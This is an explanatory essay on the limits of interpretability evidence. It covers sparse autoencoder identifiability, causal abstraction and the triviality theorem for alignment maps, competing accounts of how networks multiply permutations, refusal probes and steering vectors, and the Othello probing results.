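We have no list of a real model's true features to check SAEs against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. The first had fixed, random dictionary vectors, so training could only change when they were used. The second had a fixed, random encoder. The third, which they called soft-frozen, could adjust its dictionary vectors but had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

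The soft-frozen SAE almost matched an ordinary one. In one comparison, it reproduced 79% of the variance and the ordinary SAE reproduced 85%. In another, a language model given descriptions of the latents predicted when they would be active with 88% accuracy for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% for the ordinary one. The soft-frozen SAE also did as well at editing facts in the model being studied, such as making it place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there.

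But a soft-frozen SAE is far from random. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The SAE with a completely fixed dictionary is a stricter comparison, and it did clearly worse at reconstruction (58%) and at editing facts (about 0.6 on a scale where ordinary SAEs scored 0.73). It matched ordinary SAEs when the task was to find a single latent that detected a given concept, such as the sentiment of a text. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will probably correlate with almost any concept.

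As Korznikov and colleagues say, these results undermine the tests more than they undermine SAEs. Agreement between runs may be a better test in one respect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable across runs, although many still scored well for interpretability.

### Attempts at repair

One response is to put the latents in a fixed order. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train an SAE to reconstruct activations from its first latent alone, then from its first two, and so on, which pushes the most useful latents to the front. They prove that this recovers the true atoms in order of frequency, provided that the atoms are already unique apart from their order. The theorem therefore removes only the ambiguity in the atoms' order, which is the most harmless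 kind.

On artificial data, ordering the latents raised their average similarity to the true atoms from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues compared their method with Matryoshka SAEs, which order latents in a few large groups. The first thousand or so latents from their method were more consistent between runs than those from Matryoshka SAEs, but the full set of 4,096 was less consistent.

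*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) addresses a more serious problem, that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still encode the same input differently. In the three-atom example, one encoder could describe (2, 1) with *a*₁ and *a*₂ and another with *a*₁ and *a*₃. Nelson and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the length of *Dz* be close to the length of *z* for any code *z* built from the latents active on two typical inputs. The three atoms violate this requirement because the code (1, 1, −√2) has length 2 but produces the zero vector.

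They prove that two SAEs that meet this requirement and reconstruct activations well must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. The theorem also assumes that latents appear in varied enough combinations, so that no two are always active together. Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design to bring real SAEs closer to these conditions. They allowed negative weights, added a penalty for breaking the length requirement, and replaced the one-step encoder with a more powerful one. The table shows how well separate runs agreed after each successive change. "Overlap" is the number of latents that both runs activate on an input, divided by the number that either activates.

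| SAE | Artificial data: dictionary similarity | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary similarity | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative weights | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With length penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With stronger encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With all three changes, the SAEs agreed almost perfectly on artificial data. On Pythia, they reconstructed activations better than ordinary TopK SAEs but agreed slightly less. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of training. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, don't come from a sparse dictionary.

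Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a better test of SAEs instead of a new design. They want latents to be "atomic interpretable units" and derive five criteria: each latent should stand for one concept, no two should stand for the same concept, together they should cover every concept, none should go unused, and only a few should be active at once. They also give more attention to the latents that contribute most to the total activation, since these influence any explanation most.

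Across more than 600 SAEs, these dominant latents were slightly harder to interpret. Given a description of a latent, a language model correctly ranked three texts by how strongly they activated it 61.8% of the time for the dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, averaging 1.64 times as many as all active latents in the median SAE. For example, one latent in one SAE responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but adding either one's dictionary vector to the activations had almost the same effect on the model's predictions.

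Such duplicates are a practical problem for anyone trying to trace a model's reasoning. But Zhang and Wang define their five criteria relative to the concepts that people want to explain. Two different dictionaries could both meet all five for different sets of concepts, so meeting them would not show that a dictionary contains the model's own features.

### Would agreement between runs be enough?

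Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, arguing that two SAEs that find different mechanisms cannot both be right. This holds if each SAE is supposed to give the only correct set of variables, but both can be right if they describe the same subspace with different axes, as the unstable latents in GPT-2 may do.

Training runs can also disagree when each has recovered the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The average similarity between the true features and their best-matching latents was 0.95, but between runs it was 0.77, because each run filled its spare latents differently. Low agreement between runs is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that an SAE has missed the model's features.

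High agreement is even less conclusive, because we can produce it without learning anything about the model. If every run kept the same random dictionary throughout training, the dictionaries would match perfectly. A shared seed may have misled researchers in a similar way. Paulo and Belrose learned that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, had used the same seed for all of them, which may partly explain why an earlier study successfully matched latents between layers using that collection.

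Using different seeds rules out this explanation, but the runs still share the same objective, data and number of latents. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions every time unless two have equal variance, but this consistency doesn't show that networks compute with principal components. Similarly, every large SAE trained on coloured shapes might learn the same nine combinations because its penalty favours them.

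Removing the stable latents in GPT-2 harms the model's predictions more than removing the unstable ones, which is evidence in their favour beyond agreement between runs. This shows that the information they carry matters, but the model may still divide that information up differently. Removing "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" would harm a network's predictions whether it used those three variables or a single variable for blue. To find out which it uses, we would have to look at what the later layers do with the activation, or decompose the network's weights instead, as some researchers do. If the later layers respond to colour and shape separately, the dictionary of nine is the wrong description of the network, even if every run reproduces it.

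## Can one network implement several different algorithms?

An algorithm describes how a network uses the features that a dictionary lists in its activations. If only one algorithm fits a network, and it computes colour and shape separately, we have good reason to think that colour and shape are the network's own variables. But several algorithms often fit, even in networks small enough for researchers to test every explanation.

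### Two readings of one neuron

The function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a network computes XOR of *x* and *y* with three hidden units,

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* + *y*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) and *h*₃ = ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*),

and that its output is (*h*₁ − 3*h*₂ − *h*₃ + 1)/2.

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
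| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To describe this as a series of logical steps, we have to decide when each unit counts as true. The second unit computes AND, because it is positive only when both inputs are 1, and the third computes NOR, which is true when neither is. The first unit has three possible values, and it computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as true, or AND if we count only 2. On either reading, the truth values of the three units determine the output for every input, so the network's activity gives us no reason to prefer one reading over the other.

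Méloux and colleagues counted such readings in a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate whose value followed from the gates before it, and found 535.8 readings on average, or more than 45,000 in total. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 did not count as a new reading, and the search left out readings that spread one gate over several neurons, so the true number is higher.

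### Causal abstraction

These readings only had to fit the network's ordinary activity. A stricter test is to change that activity and see whether the network responds as the algorithm predicts. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate between the two so that intervening on one has the same effect as the matching intervention on the other.

For example, suppose a network takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs 1 if both pairs match or neither does. The output is 1 for two squares followed by two stars, and also for a circle and a triangle followed by a star and a square. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. *B*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, *B*₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output is 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

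To test whether some part of the network carries *B*₁, we can use an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on two squares and two stars, so that *B*₁ and *B*₂ should both be 1.
2. Run it again on a circle, a triangle and two stars, so that *B*₁ should be 0, and record the part of the activation that supposedly carries *B*₁.
3. Repeat the first run, but paste in the recorded part.

Changing *B*₁ from 1 to 0 in the algorithm changes its answer from yes to no. If the network's answer also changes to no, the intervention counts as a success. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of these interventions in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

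*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where each variable is in the network. Researchers therefore usually also require each variable to have a separate part of the activation. In the simplest case, each part is a group of neurons. More often, researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activation *h* into a new list of numbers φ(*h*), and assign some of these numbers to each variable. To intervene on a variable, they swap its numbers and apply φ⁻¹ to return to an ordinary activation. A common method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find the rotation φ that gives the best IIA.

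The stricter test did not single out one explanation of the XOR network either. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, using groups of neurons as the variables. They found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 100%, not counting mappings contained in larger ones, and both algorithms had at least one.

### Larger networks and more tasks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit figures are undercounts, because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network. Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

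Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, then stopped changing significantly. This may be because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. A language model is far larger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

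Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish MNIST images of handwritten zeros and ones. It had two layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units, and only the three narrow layers were small enough to search. The search found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour of those layers. Any working circuit in the wide layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuits or at least 3,209. This shows that the problem persists with realistic inputs, although the network had narrow layers only because the researchers designed it that way.

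Recent studies have found similar ambiguity in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took small groups of neurons from pretrained models and tested every subset on ordinary questions. More than one subset was often sufficient for an answer when the model was unsure, and less often when it was confident. Two ways of disabling a neuron, setting it to zero and replacing its value with one from another input, also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

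Different circuits may implement the same algorithm, since a model could carry out the same steps in several places. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) favours this interpretation for the circuits it found in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when looking for circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

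### A map that does the algorithm's work

An alignment map can make an algorithm fit by performing some of its steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which a circuit for comparing two pairs has two intermediate variables. *D*₁ is 1 if the first pair match, as before, but *D*₂ is the final answer, which the circuit copies to its output. Nothing in the circuit records whether the second pair match.

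We can still work that out from the other two. The second pair matches exactly when *D*₁ = *D*₂, so let *B*₁ = *D*₁, and let *B*₂ be 1 if *D*₁ = *D*₂ and 0 otherwise. This translation is reversible, because *D*₂ is 1 exactly when *B*₁ = *B*₂.

Suppose both pairs match, so that all four variables are 1, and we set *B*₁ to 0 while leaving *B*₂ at 1. Translating back gives *D*₁ = 0 and *D*₂ = 0, and the circuit outputs 0, as the original algorithm would. Every other swap also succeeds, because translating back includes the step of comparing *B*₁ with *B*₂. The algorithm therefore passes the test perfectly, even though the circuit has no separate variable for the second pair.

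Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something like this is almost always possible. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs, which is true of text
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer
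- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it
- the network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer
- the network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

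The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since every input has its own activation, the activation determines the value of each of the algorithm's variables. The map can therefore put those values in separate coordinates and store everything else about the input in a spare one. Swapping a coordinate often produces a combination that never occurs normally, such as *B*₁ = 0 together with a record of an input whose first pair match. The map doesn't yet match this combination to an activation, so we can choose one that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The third condition guarantees that a suitable activation exists. Because the inputs are countable, their activations take up only a tiny part of the space, which leaves plenty to choose from.

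The resulting map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Perfect scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice by comparing rotations with nonlinear maps, which were invertible neural networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete texts that mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

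With a nonlinear map, the algorithm achieved an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. The IIA is probably this high because the map can work out the right name from the activation and then choose a new activation that makes the model produce it. A high IIA may therefore reflect what the map has learned about the task rather than what the model does.

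The complexity of the map researchers needed did change with training. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout. One-layer and two-layer maps became perfect only later in training, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues suspect that training gradually builds the algorithm into the model and that a simple map detects it, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

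The location of a variable can also depend on the choice of map. In a small network trained to compare two pairs, the expected variables were easy to find using rotations in the first layer but much harder in the third. With a nonlinear map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so the rotation results alone don't establish where the network does the comparison.

The maps have limits. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with another, IIA was low. In the small network, no map could make an algorithm that copies the first object score much above 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small.

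### Does a rock implement every algorithm?

The theorem resembles Newman's objection to claims about pure structure. In both cases, the claim is only that a suitable relation or map exists, and we can construct one to fit. The version about Ramsey sentences is especially close. A Ramsey sentence implies little about hidden things except how many there are. Similarly, if we allow any map, saying that a network implements an algorithm adds little to saying that it gives the right outputs and has enough neurons.

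Philosophers of mind have debated a similar question about computation. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at four successive moments, *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄, are all different. If we define A as "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and B as "*r*₂ or *r*₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B.

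Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind means having states with the right causal roles. He had once defended a computational version of it himself. If every system with the right behaviour also has the right internal states, then requiring those states adds nothing to requiring the behaviour, and functionalism "would imply behaviourism", as Putnam is quoted in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026).

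Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the rock's one sequence of states is not enough to implement an automaton, because the automaton's rules also specify what would have happened if it had started in B or received a different input. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that computers are useful only because they are reliable in this way. A calculator, for example, has to give the right answer to whichever sum we enter. Chalmers also argued that the automata relevant to minds have states with several components, and that each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

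Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that any open physical system implements a single run of any automaton over a limited time. *From Maps to Metabolism* still uses Putnam's argument to deny that computation is enough for consciousness.

The theorem about networks holds even under Chalmers's first requirement, because an alignment map has to give the right result for every input and every swap, and so covers what would have happened as well as what did. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

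Requiring each variable in the algorithm to match a separate group of neurons would help, because the theorem's maps can mix all the neurons in a layer. But it would also exclude many findings that researchers consider genuine. In earlier work on comparing pairs, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons until they rotated the activations. The requirement also would not make explanations unique, since Méloux and colleagues used separate neurons and still found two algorithms that fitted perfectly.

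The parallel fails because Newman's list of pairs covers all its objects from the start, leaving no new cases that could prove it wrong. Interpretability researchers can decide in advance which maps to allow, fit one to some inputs and test it on others. Maps can fail this test, as some did on new names. Allowing only rotations also means that a claimed match could be false, because for most algorithms and networks there may be no rotation that works. In the circuit where *D*₂ is already the final answer, for example, no rotation followed by a cut-off can recover *B*₂ from *D*₁ and *D*₂. *B*₂ is 1 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and no straight line separates those two pairs of points.

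### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementation. On their view, even a strange map gives real control over a network, since anyone who has it can change one variable at a time and predict the result. But it may not provide a good explanation. They say it would be hard to ask for more than such a map if we only wanted to understand a single network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs. Usually, though, we want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after more training.

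Their example is a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. Suppose we say the child does this by checking each pair and then comparing the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect them to succeed with arrows in place of faces, because the same steps apply. If they fail, the explanation was wrong, or at least too general. A map that works only as a lookup table for shapes and faces gives us no basis for predicting how the child will do with arrows.

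Geiger and colleagues suggest that an algorithm will predict new behaviour only if its variables correspond to ones "native to how the system works". This might justify using linear maps for language models. They cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. But they expect the right restriction on the maps to vary between tasks and kinds of system, and some small recurrent networks store sequences nonlinearly.

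This seems a good reply to the theorem, because it gives a reason to reject most of the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. Geiger and colleagues also emphasise how hard these maps were to learn, but this is less convincing, since nonlinear maps did very well on most of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried. The reply also doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm will pass, because two algorithms with different intermediate steps could predict new behaviour equally well. The XOR network shows how easily that could happen when a task has few possible inputs.

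### Two accounts of how networks multiply permutations

Interpretability researchers have disagreed about which algorithm small networks with one hidden layer use to multiply permutations. A permutation is a way to rearrange items, and five items have 120 permutations. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one and then the other. The permutations form a group, a set whose members can be combined and undone.

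Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks convert permutations into matrices, so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. Mathematicians call such a conversion a representation. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its inputs *a* and *b*, and scores each possible answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for *abc*⁻¹. If *c* is correct, this matrix leaves everything in place, which gives the largest possible trace. For example, if the matrices only rearrange five coordinates, the trace is the number of coordinates that stay in place, which is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for any other.

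The evidence looked strong because just two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's outputs and nearly all of the weights that encode its inputs. Removing the rest of the outputs' variation did not hurt performance.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. It found that neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of permutations such as all those that move item 1 to place 5. For example, suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the first permutation moves item 1 to place *a*, and the second moves the item in place *b* to place 5, a neuron computes the value of *b* minus the value of *a*. The result is zero exactly when *a* and *b* are the same place, which means that the two permutations together move item 1 to place 5. Enough neurons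 of this kind can identify the whole product of the two permutations.

A ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so a single neuron gives the same output for a negative total as for a match. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value would improve the networks' performance, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as their account also predicted. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of one-by-one matrices, and argued that cosets could explain most of the evidence for the earlier account.

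Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested the explanations by turning them into proofs about accuracy. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones.
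4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

A wrong explanation can only weaken a guarantee produced this way, not make it false. The calculation also has to be faster than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, because otherwise we could get the same guarantee without any explanation.

In 100 trained networks, whose true accuracy was 100%, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier account either, because it did not cover how the ReLUs multiply matrices. They then found that the matrices in a network rearrange a small set of vectors, a structure that both groups had missed. For the most common representation, these vectors are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. An explanation based on them guaranteed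 an average accuracy of 50.4%, with guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. It took about a third of the time needed to check every input.

The two apparently rival accounts are both parts of the new, more detailed explanation, which shows why each had good evidence. A neuron with this structure depends on only one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also has the same value throughout a coset, because all the permutations in a coset move a given vector to the same place. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron with both properties must have the new structure. Each earlier account therefore described individual neurons correctly, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together.

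The dispute also shows how little a successful intervention can prove. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and got similar results. A tight accuracy guarantee is stronger evidence for an explanation, but it does not rule out a different explanation that would give an equally good guarantee. A weak guarantee might only mean that someone translated the explanation into a proof badly.

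Later research extended these results to other groups. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, use approximate cosets, so one account covers both tasks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, for a class of groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter, training an idealised, extremely wide network spreads its neurons evenly over all non-trivial representations.

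Real networks use only some of the representations, and which ones they use varies between training runs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which ones a network uses only after training, and that because of this variation, networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. So even if we understand the general method correctly, we still have to find out which version of it a particular network has learned.

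## Do probes and steering show which concept a direction carries?

Nobody has fully worked out the algorithm that a large language model runs, so most evidence about its concepts concerns single directions. A probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations, and steering shows that adding a direction changes what the model does. Both can succeed with a direction that the model does not use for that concept.

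### Three levels of causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort this evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a model that refuses some prompts.

Suppose a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This association supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might represent something else that affects both these activations and the refusal. The model may not even use the information the probe extracts. Joshi and colleagues cite Yanai Elazar and others, who found that how easily a probe can extract a property is not correlated with how much the property matters to the model's task.

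In an intervention, researchers replace or shift the activations at one layer and measure how often the model then refuses. If it refuses more often, changing the activations at that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't yet show that we have found *the* refusal mechanism, since changes elsewhere might work equally well, or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into complying).

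A counterfactual concerns one particular case. If the model has complied with a harmful prompt, for example, we can ask what activation would have made it refuse that prompt. An average effect doesn't answer this, because a steering vector might raise the refusal rate from 40% to 70% across a set of prompts without changing the response to this one. We also can't infer from the answer for one prompt what would happen on another.

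Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable in practice, because they require a model of everything that would have stayed the same. This seems too pessimistic about raw activations, since a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, with the same random seed and one activation changed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, we need to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm, and that is what we were trying to discover.

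### Wording that outruns the evidence

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and placed each claim's method and wording separately on the ladder. They recorded a gap if the wording was on a higher rung than the method. They put "encodes" on the top rung, so a paper that used only a probe but wrote that the model "encodes" a property had a gap of two rungs.

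The researchers found a gap in 53.5% of claims and a two-rung gap in 12.4%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers. The average gap rate was highest in papers about finding circuits, at 64%, and lowest in applied work, at 35%.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of labels with human oversight. When seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, labelled the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share they marked as having a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Agreement on the rung of each claim's wording was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on confidence in each label was only 0.11. In the main set, Claude Opus 4.5 was less confident about larger gaps, but this may be specific to that model because the models agreed so little on confidence.

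The figure also depends on how one interprets certain words. The study counted "may encode" as strongly as "encodes". Excluding gaps that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" would reduce the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors contradicts their scoring by giving "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, the lowest rung. They warn against citing the study as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. The study measures how strongly a reader could interpret the wording, and "about half" is only a rough estimate of that.

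### Steering vectors with the same effect

Steering provides evidence from the second rung, but many vectors can have the same effect. Suppose the later layers of a network use only the sum of two entries in an activation, as the sealed machine used only *a* + *b*. Adding (2, 0), (1, 1) or (5, −3) raises the sum by 2. All three therefore produce the same output, so we couldn't tell from outputs which was the "real" steering vector.

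Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version. Adding *αv* to an activation, where *α* is the steering strength, changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens by approximately *αJv*. The matrix *J* records how sensitive each score is to each entry of the activation. If the later layers ignore some direction *v*₀, then *Jv*₀ = 0, so

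*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*.

We can add any multiple of *v*₀ in the same way, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The proof relies on an unstated assumption. *J* changes from prompt to prompt, so *v*₀ has to be a direction that has no effect on the later layers' output for any prompt, and nothing guarantees that one exists. A language model has many more possible tokens than activation entries, so each entry has many chances to affect a score. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, though, that in practice most directions have very little effect. The approximation also holds only for fairly weak steering.

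To test the result, they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, two open-weight chat models, towards five traits: formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added random vectors at right angles to this steering vector and used other models to score the traits in the resulting text. They compared the scores using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average *d* was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

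The other tests were less clear. With 50 random vectors, the average rose above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. Some differences were much larger when the researchers changed the kind of prompt, and those for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 even with the original kind. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noisy classifiers could equally have hidden real differences in the first test.

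Another comparison used a second steering vector for each trait, the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, this vector had a cosine similarity of −0.54 to the original, so it pointed partly the opposite way, yet the two produced similar sentiment scores. Very different vectors may be equivalent, or neither vector may have changed the scores much, in which case almost any two vectors would have produced similar scores.

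The random vectors seem to have affected the model's later layers. Adding one with the same length as the steering vector moved the next-token scores, a more sensitive measure than a trait classifier, between 54% and 105% as far as the steering vector did. The scores would not have moved if the later layers had been unaffected.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further than adding a random one to it. But replacing is a larger change, because it also removes the steering vector. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length is a change √2 times as long as adding the perpendicular one. If all directions mattered equally, the effect of adding would be about 0.71 times the effect of replacing. The ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen. They were lower for Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68, as we would expect if its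 steering vectors affected the scores more than random ones do.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions the later layers ignore. They counted the directions in which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts, but 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, whatever the later layers respond to. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions they counted were the ones in their proof.

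The experiments show that trait scores are too coarse to single out a steering vector, but the alternatives may still affect the model differently.

### What the weights add

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe their setting as white-box because the researcher can read and change one layer's activations, but they count two vectors as equivalent if the final outputs match. Someone with the weights can do better by calculating *J* for many prompts, finding the directions that have no effect, and removing them from the steering vector. In the example with two entries, this turns both (2, 0) and (5, −3) into (1, 1), the shortest vector that raises the sum by 2. In the residual stream, rotating the axes doesn't change which vector is shortest, because rotation preserves length.

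They can also examine the earlier layers. Suppose polite text increases only the first entry of the activation. Then the earlier layers write politeness along (1, 0), while the later layers respond most strongly along (1, 1). Both are facts about the network, and either could reasonably be called its politeness direction. Someone who only steers the model and reads its replies would learn neither. The ambiguity in the proof therefore comes largely from relying on behaviour.

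The weights do not determine what the direction should be called. Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction found by comparing honest and dishonest texts might equally well represent formality, if the honest texts were also more formal. They suggest labeling the direction together with the set of comparisons that produced it. Testing the direction on honest but informal texts could then show that one of the two labels is wrong. This test works only if someone thinks of the rival label, which can take time even in a setting as simple as a board game.

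### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips the colour of any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from the moves so far, without giving it any description of the board. Nonlinear probes read the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activations much more accurately than linear ones, so the network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

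Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's, so a disc's label depends on whose turn it is. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy. A linear probe for black, white and empty never exceeded 75%, though a nonlinear one reached 98.7%.

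Algebra explains the difference. Let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then *m* = *ct* is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since *t*² = 1, we also have *c* = *mt*. A network that stores *m* and *t* along separate directions therefore contains the colours too, but reading them requires multiplying *m* by *t*, which a linear probe cannot do. The probe could still identify the empty squares and guess the colours of the rest, which would make it right about 75% of the time if half the board is full.

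*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared these probes with predictors that used only the list of moves to identify who had placed each disc, and ignored later changes of colour. Such a predictor was right about black, white and empty 80% of the time, which was better than the linear probe for colour. For mine and yours, the predictor scored 81% and the linear probe 99%.

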